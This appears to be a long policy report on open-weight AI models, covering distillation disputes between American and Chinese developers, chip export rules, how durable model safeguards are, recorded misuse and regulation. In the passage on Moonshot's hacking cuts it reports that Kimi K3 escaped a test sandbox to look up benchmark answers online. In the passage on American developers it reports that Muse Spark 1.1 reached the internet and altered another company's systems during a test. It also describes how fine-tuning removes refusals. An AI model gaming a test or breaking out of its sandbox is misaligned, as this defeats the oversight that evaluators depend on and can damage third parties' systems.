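| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | Has a model consult only the most relevant earlier text, which saves computation | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Z.ai's GLM-5, February 2026 |

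Ideas spread in both directions between the United States and China, and from small teams to large companies. The transfer in the last row took less than five months, even though Z.ai had to build the method into a new model and train it.

Companies can keep new methods secret, and the leading American ones now publish much less than they used to. But secret methods are hard to protect for long, because employees change jobs and competitors who know that something is possible can look for their own way to do it. Practical experience spreads more slowly. A paper can describe a training run on 5,000 chips in a few pages, but engineers who can keep such a run going when chips fail every day are hard to hire.

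### Learning from a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described the modern version in 2015. For each input, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible output, and training adjusts the student until its probabilities are close to the teacher's. These probabilities contain more information than the answer alone. Asked for the capital of Australia, a teacher might assign 90% to Canberra and 8% to Sydney, and the student would learn both the right answer and which wrong answer is plausible.

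Customers of a closed model usually see only its words. A developer can still send it questions, collect the answers, and train the student to make the same answers more likely. For a question *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training minimises

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability the student gives each token after seeing the question and the tokens before it. This is ordinary fine-tuning on text that another model wrote. For that reason the researcher Nathan Lambert prefers to call it training on synthetic data, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

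A small dataset can be enough to improve a particular skill. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In 2024, researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B. They paid for each answer once and could reuse it as often as they liked.

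Distillation itself is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. A Chinese company that opens an account under a false name to collect answers for distillation is therefore breaking its contract, though it is unclear whether it is also infringing intellectual property.

### The American accusation

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It says the companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and have used intermediaries to get around regional restrictions. It describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not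 merely a supplement".

The advisory gives no evidence that outsiders could check, and some of its details are wrong or misleading. It says that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, and it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among them. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period and long after DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, but OpenAI published that model under a licence that lets anyone use it for almost any purpose.

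American companies have published some of their own figures. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot in September. Anthropic counted nearly 200 million across all the suspected campaigns, according to *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026). Anthropic can see the accounts and the questions, so it is better placed to know than most outsiders, but it competes with the companies it accuses.

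China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report for the state-run Global Times, quotes the ministry's view that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been more accommodating in private. AsiaOne reports that at a meeting in Chengdu in July, they told American counterparts they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

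The double-standard argument is partly right. American researchers trained early chatbots such as Stanford's Alpaca on the answers of OpenAI's models, and Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Western laboratories now use Chinese models as teachers. But Fudan University also relies on a weaker example, the coding model Composer 2, which the American company Cursor built by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot had published that model's weights, and using published weights is different from using false accounts to collect answers that a company has tried to protect.

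### How much of the narrow gap distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot denied in July that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance, which it attributed to original improvements in the model's architecture.

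If each of the 23 million exchanges linked to Moonshot contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 46 billion tokens. A large model's main training might use 30 trillion, about 650 times as many. Distilled answers on this scale therefore can't be the source of most of a model's knowledge.

They could still matter a great deal in the last stage of training, when developers use much less text to teach a model to reason, write code and work as an agent. Most current benchmarks test those skills. The advisory says, for example, that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 dates from June and K3 from July, so Moonshot could have used that data only near the end of K3's training.

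Events since September offer rough evidence that distillation matters, because better protection of American models appears to have slowed two Chinese developers. Z.ai missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and one person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed that company's work too.

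But if distillation were the core of the companies' progress, the safeguards should have done more than slow that progress. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro in November, 64 days behind on Raschka's index. DeepSeek also invented three of the four methods in the table above, and it could not have copied them from a closed model's answers. The evidence, most of it from anonymous sources, supports the view that distillation saves Chinese developers some months of work on each model better than the view that they would have no competitive models without it.

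A seller of closed models can try to withhold this input. It can close suspicious accounts and hide its model's reasoning. It can also subtly alter its answers to suspected distillers, as the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend, but this could harm honest customers whom it has misidentified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspected distillation through an industry body in early 2026.

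Making models harder to copy works only if every seller of a good enough model does it. Constantin reports that when OpenAI and Anthropic did this, Moonshot started using Google's and Meta's models instead. Open-weight models make control harder still. Someone who has downloaded the weights can distil the model without an account, and can see its full output probabilities as well as its words. Once a strong open model has a capability, other developers can copy it into their own models without anyone's permission.

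### Chips for running, serving and training

Free data and software are of little use without chips, and how many chips someone needs depends on what they want to do. The illustrative calculations below use Kimi K3.1 Pro because its size is public.

| Task | Assumptions | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run one compressed copy | 1.4 terabytes of weights; Nvidia B300 chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each | 8, in a single server |
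| Run one copy at full precision | 5.6 terabytes of weights; the same chips | At least 20, so three servers of 8 |
| Serve a very popular model | 14.7 trillion tokens a week; 50,000 tokens a second per server | About 3,900, in 486 servers |
| Train the model from scratch | 30 trillion tokens; H100 chips that each do 400 trillion useful calculations a second | About 6,000 for three months |

A small company can afford to run a single copy of a model. Renting a B300 chip cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to an index that The Business Times cites, so eight would cost about $58 an hour, or $41,000 for a month of continuous use. Someone with less money can choose a smaller model. Mozilla found in September that the best model that could run on one server scored ten points below the top score on a general index, and the best that could run on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

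Serving the public takes far more, so Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers in July. The weekly total in the table is the Global Times' figure for what Tencent's Hy4-preview processed on OpenRouter in early September.

Training is the most demanding task. The run in the table would take about 13 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for its much smaller V3 in 2024. Both figures cover only the final run, and the experiments before it can use as much computing again.

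Governments can control chips much more easily than data. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them using equipment that only a few firms can supply. Each chip is a physical object that someone has to ship, install and power. Amodei argues in Anthropic's July statement that withholding chips is the most direct way to stop China from building more powerful models than the United States, because such models need more chips and China makes too few of its own. He wants action against distillation partly because it needs less computation than training from scratch, and so lets Chinese companies "partially evade chip bans".

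### The rule on renting chips abroad

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its rules for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, by reviewing exports to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The conditions included independent testing and checks on who would use the chips remotely.

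In November the department introduced a rule on renting computing power. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which took effect on the 19th, applies to data centres anywhere in the world that supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Anyone who knowingly sends advanced American chips to such a data centre needs a licence. So does a data centre that already has the chips and later starts supplying these companies. Data centres that were already supplying them when the rule took effect have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

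The department measures volume by total processing performance, which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The rule applies above a total of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 750 H100s or, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), 330 of the newer B200s. If several data centres work together as one, the rule counts them as a single data centre.

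This limit would greatly hinder a company that wants to train a large model from scratch. On the assumptions in the table, 750 H100s would need about two years to train K3.1 Pro. But the limit hardly affects other uses:

- **Running models:** 750 H100s have enough memory for about 40 compressed copies of K3.1 Pro.
- **Distillation:** training K3.1 Pro on the 46 billion tokens in the earlier example would take a little over a day.
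- **Small adaptations:** fine-tuning it on ten million tokens would take about 20 seconds.

Real runs would be slower because chips spend time waiting for one another, but the differences are so large that this hardly matters. The rule targets the production of new frontier models and barely affects the use and adaptation of existing ones. It also removed an earlier control on exporting model weights, which the government had never enforced.

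A Chinese company might avoid the limit by renting fewer than 750 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres. It would then have to use each site for separate experiments or coordinate a training run over slow links, which is possible but inefficient. To make smuggling and evasion harder, the rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

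### What the rule may do to open models

Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains its models on rented computers, which it has sought mainly abroad. KIberblick, citing The Information, writes that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to developing Kimi K3. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that losing all overseas access could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027.

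陳 reports that Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips at an Indonesian data centre. At the rental price above, that money would pay for about 2,400 chips for a year, several times the number the rule allows without a licence. The company is now renting more capacity in Europe, but the same limit applies to data centres there.

Less frequent releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose Moonshot's major models each arrived 64 days behind, as K3.1 Pro did, and no other open developer released anything better between them. The lag would average about five months if the releases were six months apart, and about eight months if they were a year apart.

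The effect could be smaller than Moonshot's estimate, which assumes a complete loss of overseas access, because the rule allows licences and some unlicensed use. Moonshot could also use Chinese chips, and plans to approach their makers. Z.ai has already started using its own data centre with Chinese chips. But one of Reuters' sources said the new American rule could still delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later, so Chinese chips do not yet seem able to replace rented American ones.

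Shortages also encourage developers to use fewer chips. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, the company says, performs as well as models three or four times as large. If that is true and Z.ai publishes its method, other developers could use it within months. Chip controls can therefore slow the companies they target while helping to create techniques that reduce everyone's need for chips.

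### How diffuse the base is

Access to open models is very widespread. By early April 2026, developers had published more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and 27,000 from Meta's Llama, according to Fudan University.

But most of this variety starts from a few models. Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to figures Sequoia Capital cites from the ATOM report on open models. Economists measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share and adding the results. Qwen alone contributes 0.69², or 0.48. Dividing 1 by the total gives the number of equally popular model families that would produce the same concentration, which here is at most 2.1. Thousands of people adapt open models, but their dependence on the original developers is about as concentrated as if only two developers supplied them equally.

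The most heavily used models are a little more varied, although by Mozilla's count Chinese companies also built most of those on OpenRouter. The six companies in the American advisory include most of the leading open-weight developers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral and Nvidia have also published weights. A government that wanted to stop new open releases would therefore have to persuade perhaps a dozen companies, mostly in China and the United States.

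Nearly all of those companies depend on either advanced chips that the American government can restrict or Chinese chips that are still in short supply, and several also save time by learning from closed American models. Universities and public consortia have free data and software, so they could continue without those companies, but the largest version of Apertus has one-fortieth as many weights as K3.1 Pro.

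The ability to use and adapt today's open models is widespread and permanent, but only a small group of developers can produce better ones, and governments can still influence that group. If all these developers stopped publishing, a small company could still rent eight chips and run K3.1 Pro, but it would have no realistic way to train a successor.

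## What happens to safeguards, and to misuse, after release

The few developers that can train the strongest open models can also build safeguards into them before release. How long these safeguards last depends on what they change in the model. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its answers but leaves the underlying knowledge in its weights. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data can prevent the model from learning it. In tests on biology, this has proved much more durable than refusal training, but a similar approach worked less well when Moonshot tried it with hacking.

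### Refusals and unlearning

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, and a small amount of training can remove its refusals. Most people who want such a model can download a modified copy that someone else has already published. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open models with their safeguards removed. Hundreds of these are based on gpt-oss, the model OpenAI delayed for extra safety tests.

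Some models can be misused without modification. British and American testers found that Kimi K3 helped them attack software and computer networks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Unlearning goes further than refusal training by trying to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. In one version, circuit breaking, developers train the model to scramble its internal calculations when it processes text on a dangerous subject. But *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites studies in which the knowledge came back after rephrased questions, hostile fine-tuning or even fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. This is probably because unlearning mostly hides knowledge through shallow changes in behaviour, which more training can reverse. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore undo the protection by accident.

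Inventors of such defences have tended to overrate them. Their papers often report that a defence withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (small adjustments of the weights), but outside testers have put the limit at several hundred, according to research cited in *TamperBench* (2026). This is partly because each team chooses its own attacks, while an attacker needs only one that works. *TamperBench* therefore provides a shared set and applies nine attacks to 21 open models.

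### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model would stay ignorant of a subject it had never read about. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model read ordinary text. For the others, the team first removed documents related to biological threats:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on relevant biology.
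2. A program searched the training text for these terms and approved every document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total.
3. Under the strict filter, the team discarded all the other documents. Under a milder one, a small AI classifier reviewed those from the final stage of training and let nearly half of them back in.

Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The team tested the models on harmless facts, such as those about laboratory techniques, that overlap with dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, where random guessing would score 25%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also added a harder test in which a model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on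 the harder test. They showed no overall loss in subjects outside biology.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the knowledge that had been removed from their training data, by training them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best earlier methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.

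This is strong evidence that filtering lasts longer than unlearning, but a determined attacker could do much more than the team, whose attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. That would cost less than $250 even at the November rental price of the newer B300. The attack used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training.

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the passage, but every defence failed when the team combined fine-tuning with supplied passages. They note that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. It could add more if it can explain and combine a hundred papers that a novice would not understand.

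The team also tried to strengthen filtering by training models on false biology. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the test scores it was meant to lower.

Hacking knowledge is probably harder to filter from training data than biology. Repairing a software flaw requires much of the same knowledge as exploiting it, and text about both appears throughout ordinary programming material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two relevant open questions: whether filtering can limit harmful skills that are closely tied to useful ones, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also describes such cases as difficult, but presents filtering as the safer choice while protections added after training remain weak.

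### Two newer methods

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by training a model to be bad at an unwanted subject. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts text more accurately. They alternated this with adjustments in the opposite direction on medical text, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. To predict new medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, a model with a billion weights then needed fine-tuning on more than 20 times as many tokens as a model protected by filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at text it was supposed to learn, though this trade-off improved in larger models.

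Suppose filtering alone forces an attacker to fine-tune on 100 million tokens, and suppression raises that to 2 billion. For a model with as many active weights as K3.1 Pro, the extra training would take about 870 H100-hours and cost a few thousand dollars. The attacker might find it harder to get enough text than enough chips. Medical papers are plentiful, but there may not be 2 billion tokens about making viruses spread more easily, so restricting new biological data could make this kind of protection last longer.

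Filtering is also "a blunt instrument", in Anthropic's words, because a developer that wants one version with advanced virology for vetted laboratories and another without it for everyone else has to train two models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) produced both versions in a single training run in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a project of the research company AE Studio with Anthropic. They added a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model trained on virology text, it used both its general weights and its virology modules, but training changed the modules more often. Deleting the modules afterwards removed most of what the model had learned about virology.

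The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting modules worked nearly as well as filtering the training text, and the resulting models resisted hostile fine-tuning about as well. An unlearning method failed because fine-tuning restored almost all the knowledge. The modular method beat filtering when half the training text had no subject labels, which matters because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly. Keeping or deleting each of the four modules gives 16 possible versions of the model. A developer could publish the version without any modules and offer the others to vetted customers on its own servers, though it would then have to protect the modules from theft.

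Roland and colleagues also trained models of up to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, those without a virology module fell further behind unrestricted models of the same size, but they still knew more virology than smaller models without the module. As an invented example, suppose deleting the module lowers a small model's score from 40 to 30 and a large model's from 90 to 60. The large model loses three times as many points but still scores higher than the small one did with its module. A limit on what everyone can download would have to consider the capability that remains, which is 60 in this example.

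| Method | Largest model tested | What it achieved | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | 6.9 billion weights | Made it harder to use dangerous passages as well as to recall facts | Ordinary fine-tuning quickly undid it |
| Filtering | 6.9 billion | Withstood fine-tuning on 305 million tokens | The model could use passages that someone supplied |
| Suppression during training | 1 billion | Raised the fine-tuning needed more than 20 times above filtering | Made the model slightly worse at other text |
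| Removable modules | 5 billion | Came close to filtering while producing several versions at once | Nobody has yet turned such a model into a working assistant |

K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the largest models in the table. In Anthropic's July statement, Dario Amodei cited the modular research as a promising way to make open models safer, but Anthropic has not used it in its own commercial models.

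### What Moonshot's cuts removed

Moonshot tried to limit hacking skills in a model that people actually use, by cutting material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training. Constantin gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% |
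| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5% |

The cuts doubled the number of tasks the model failed, but the difference may matter little to an attacker. If a company's software had two exploitable flaws and success on each were independent, the released model would exploit at least one of them 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the uncut version.

The effect was small partly because Moonshot AI built K3.1 Pro from an existing model, K3. The company describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, across hundreds of subjects. The weights therefore still contained whatever K3 had learned about hacking, and the cuts could only affect what the model learned later.

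General ability probably restored much of the rest. A model that gets better at reading unfamiliar code, making plans and correcting its own mistakes has most of what it needs to exploit a flaw, even if nobody trains it on attacks. K3 had already shown how these skills overlap when it escaped an isolated test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot's scores can't separate the two explanations. Separating them would require training a large model from scratch without the material, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology, and then giving it the same programming training.

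Moonshot aimed not to extend what freely available models can do, and by its own test it succeeded, because DeepSeek's model scored higher. But K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated company networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro took over a small network in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Mythos 5, and succeeded once on a harder version that Mythos 5 did not complete. These are too few attempts to rank the two models. Neither could take over the hardest network, and none of the networks had human defenders.

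K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, so the testers had no safeguard to remove. Each successful attack cost about $42. Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos 5 so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests. The cuts to K3.1 Pro's training were no substitute for these controls.

### Recorded misuse

Criminals and armies have used open models for years. As in the marginal-risk test, how much the open weights contributed depends on whether a closed model would have done the job.

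Open models have mattered most for sexual imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, reported in October 2023 that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 and judged nearly 3,000 of them illegal. The offenders relied mainly on Stable Diffusion, an image model they could run on their own computers, where no company would see or block their requests.

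Open weights also let people adapt an image model to depict a particular person. In a 2025 study, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford found almost 35,000 such adaptations available online. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the adaptations depicted women. Many were meant for making sexual images of people without their consent.

Stability AI removed explicit images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, but version 1.5 was already public, and people who wanted to generate such images kept using it. The company that had published version 1.5 deleted it from Hugging Face in 2024, but other copies stayed online.

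A closed model can be used for similar harm if its provider allows it. In January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, a hosted model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. After governments in several countries objected, xAI restricted the feature, which no company could have done for the copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

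Open weights probably mattered less in the best-known military case. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had fine-tuned an early version of Meta's Llama on 100,000 military dialogues to build a chatbot called ChatBIT. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but that made no practical difference. By then, Chinese companies had strong models of their own and could have given the army a private copy. A closed American model would have been a poor alternative, because an army would not want to send its secrets to an American company's servers.

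Cyberattackers have often used whatever model was easiest to get. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software that used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for searching victims' computers and copying their documents. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. The attackers sent their requests to a copy of the model hosted by Hugging Face rather than downloading it, so a closed model that accepted the same harmless-looking requests would have worked as well. Also in 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined two criminal chatbots sold under the name WormGPT and found that one used Mistral's open-weight Mixtral and the other used Grok.

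Some of the most serious recorded attacks used closed models. Anthropic reported in 2025 that one criminal had used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations, and that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude against about 30 targets, breaking into a few of them. Anthropic could close the accounts and warn the victims.

| Use | What the open weights added | Would a closed model have served? |
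|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children and of real people | Privacy, adaptation to particular people, and no filters | Only if its provider had weak filters, and only until it improved them |
| ChatBIT | A private copy that the army could adapt | Yes, if a Chinese developer had supplied it |
| WormGPT chatbots | Freedom from account closures | Yes: one of the two used Grok |
| Russian-linked spying software | Very little, because Hugging Face hosted the model | Yes |
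| Extortion and spying with Claude | Nothing | The attackers used one |

### What the missing records hide

This evidence understates the misuse of open models, because nobody keeps records of what people do with private copies. CSET observes that oversight depends on users being open about what they do, and criminals are not. Anthropic can find an attack in its own logs, but Moonshot has no logs of an attack by someone running Kimi K3.1 Pro on rented chips.

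Suppose 100 criminal groups use closed models and 100 use private copies of open ones. If providers detect 30% of the groups on their servers, and police and security companies discover 3% of those with private copies, the public record will contain 30 closed cases and three open ones. A reader might wrongly conclude that ten times as many criminal groups use closed models as open ones.

The known cases are also unusual. Investigators could identify the model behind the Russian-linked software because the program accessed it through a public service. If the attackers had run their own copy, they would have gained more from the open weights and been harder to catch. Sexual images are easier to find because offenders share them. There is therefore more evidence of how people misuse open image models than of how they misuse open language models.

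Investigators can also mistake research for crime. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The ransomware turned out to be an experiment by researchers at New York University. Counts of modified models can likewise overstate criminal use, because people also download them for fiction, research and curiosity.

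Defenders benefit from open models too, at least in cybersecurity. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models in 2026 to fend off an attack by OpenAI's models. An open model helps in such an emergency because no provider can refuse to analyse malicious code or suspend the defender's account. But a woman whose face someone has put into a sexual image gains nothing comparable from having the same model. Amodei therefore has good reason to reject the general claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, though the opposite would be just as hard to prove from these cases.

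Most of the recorded cyberattacks also happened before open models could carry out a long attack alone. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the capabilities of today's best closed models in 2027. The small role of open models in the 2025 attacks is therefore a poor guide to their role once anyone can run models that capable privately.

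## Which laws can reach open models and data

A government that wants to prevent such misuse can regulate developers before they publish a model, transfers across its borders, companies that host models, or people who use them. Developers are the easiest to watch because perhaps a dozen companies publish the strongest open models, while anyone with enough hardware can run them.

### Developers' duties in Europe and California

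The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, wherever their developers are based. Offering weights for download in Europe counts as placing a model on the European market, so a Beijing company like Moonshot has duties under the Act.

Developers must normally write technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act waives the first two duties for developers that release the model's weights under a free and open-source licence and publish information about its design and use. They must still publish the data summary, which lists the main datasets and websites they used. The summary shows outsiders roughly where the data came from, but they can't use it to check what a developer removed, such as material on cyberattacks in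 Moonshot's case.

Many open-weight models don't qualify for the waiver. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict commercial use or require large users to negotiate a separate agreement. Kimi K3's licence has such a requirement for large users, so Moonshot probably has to provide the full documentation for that model.

The waiver also ends when a model poses systemic risk, meaning it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with fewer. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protection against theft achieves little once the weights are public, but the other duties apply to open and closed models alike.

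California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has no exemption for open models, but its threshold is ten times as high. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report on the model by the time it makes it available to others, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state can't block a release because a model is dangerous, so a developer could lawfully describe a serious risk and then publish the weights, provided its own plan allowed it.

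The table compares three open models with the two thresholds, using the same rule of thumb as before. The figure for K3.1 Pro is illustrative because it is based on an assumed 30 trillion training tokens.

| Model | Calculations used in training | Above the EU's threshold (10²⁵)? | Above California's (10²⁶)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | About 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Apertus, larger version | About 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
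| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 1.9 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

A model with K3.1 Pro's 104 billion active weights would pass the European threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens and the Californian one after about 160 trillion. California's SB 53 therefore probably doesn't cover the strongest open models of 2026, though it could apply to their successors. Both thresholds will become less effective as training methods improve, for the reasons Pilz and colleagues give.

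Neither law does much about people who alter a model after its release. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computation that went into the original. For K3.1 Pro, that would be about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a million times as many as fine-tuning it on ten million tokens would take. Someone who removes a model's safeguards would have no duties to the Commission, although criminal law would still apply to what they did with the model.

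### Whether Europe can enforce its rules

Developers have had these European duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher amount is the limit, so a company with less than 500 million euros in turnover could be fined more than 3% of it.

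The Commission's AI Office quickly began using its powers, sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Testing models is more demanding, and the office's evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Open weights make part of their job easier because they can download a model and test it without the developer's help.

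Collecting a fine from a company with no office or assets in Europe would be much harder. To address this, the Act requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU, except for open-source developers whose models don't pose systemic risk. The Commission's main leverage over companies with no presence in Europe is access to the European market, which matters to a company that sells subscriptions there but hardly at all to one that only gives its weights away.

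The Act also lets the Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Anthropic could comply by switching off access to Claude in Europe. Moonshot could switch off its own service and delete its files from Hugging Face, but it could not disable a copy on someone else's computer.

### American developers and the freedom to publish

The US government asks less of open developers. Its framework for reviewing frontier models is voluntary, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that, under its terms, the framework cannot be interpreted as restricting open models after their release.

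Mark MacCarthy argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that publishing a model's weights should not excuse a company from testing. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems because the testing company had set up the environment wrongly. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt it from a review that would apply if it stayed closed. His objection is persuasive, since a fault in 1.2 would be harder to correct after publication than the one in 1.1.

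A compulsory rule could face a constitutional challenge. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, notes that some commenters consider publishing weights to be speech protected by the First Amendment. They rely on cases from the 1990s, when the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing encryption code. An appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court settled the question.

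The comparison with code is uncertain, because programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read trillions of weights that way. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has argued that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. A duty to test and report before publication would probably be easier to defend than a ban, because the developer could still publish.

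### Export rules that stop at publication

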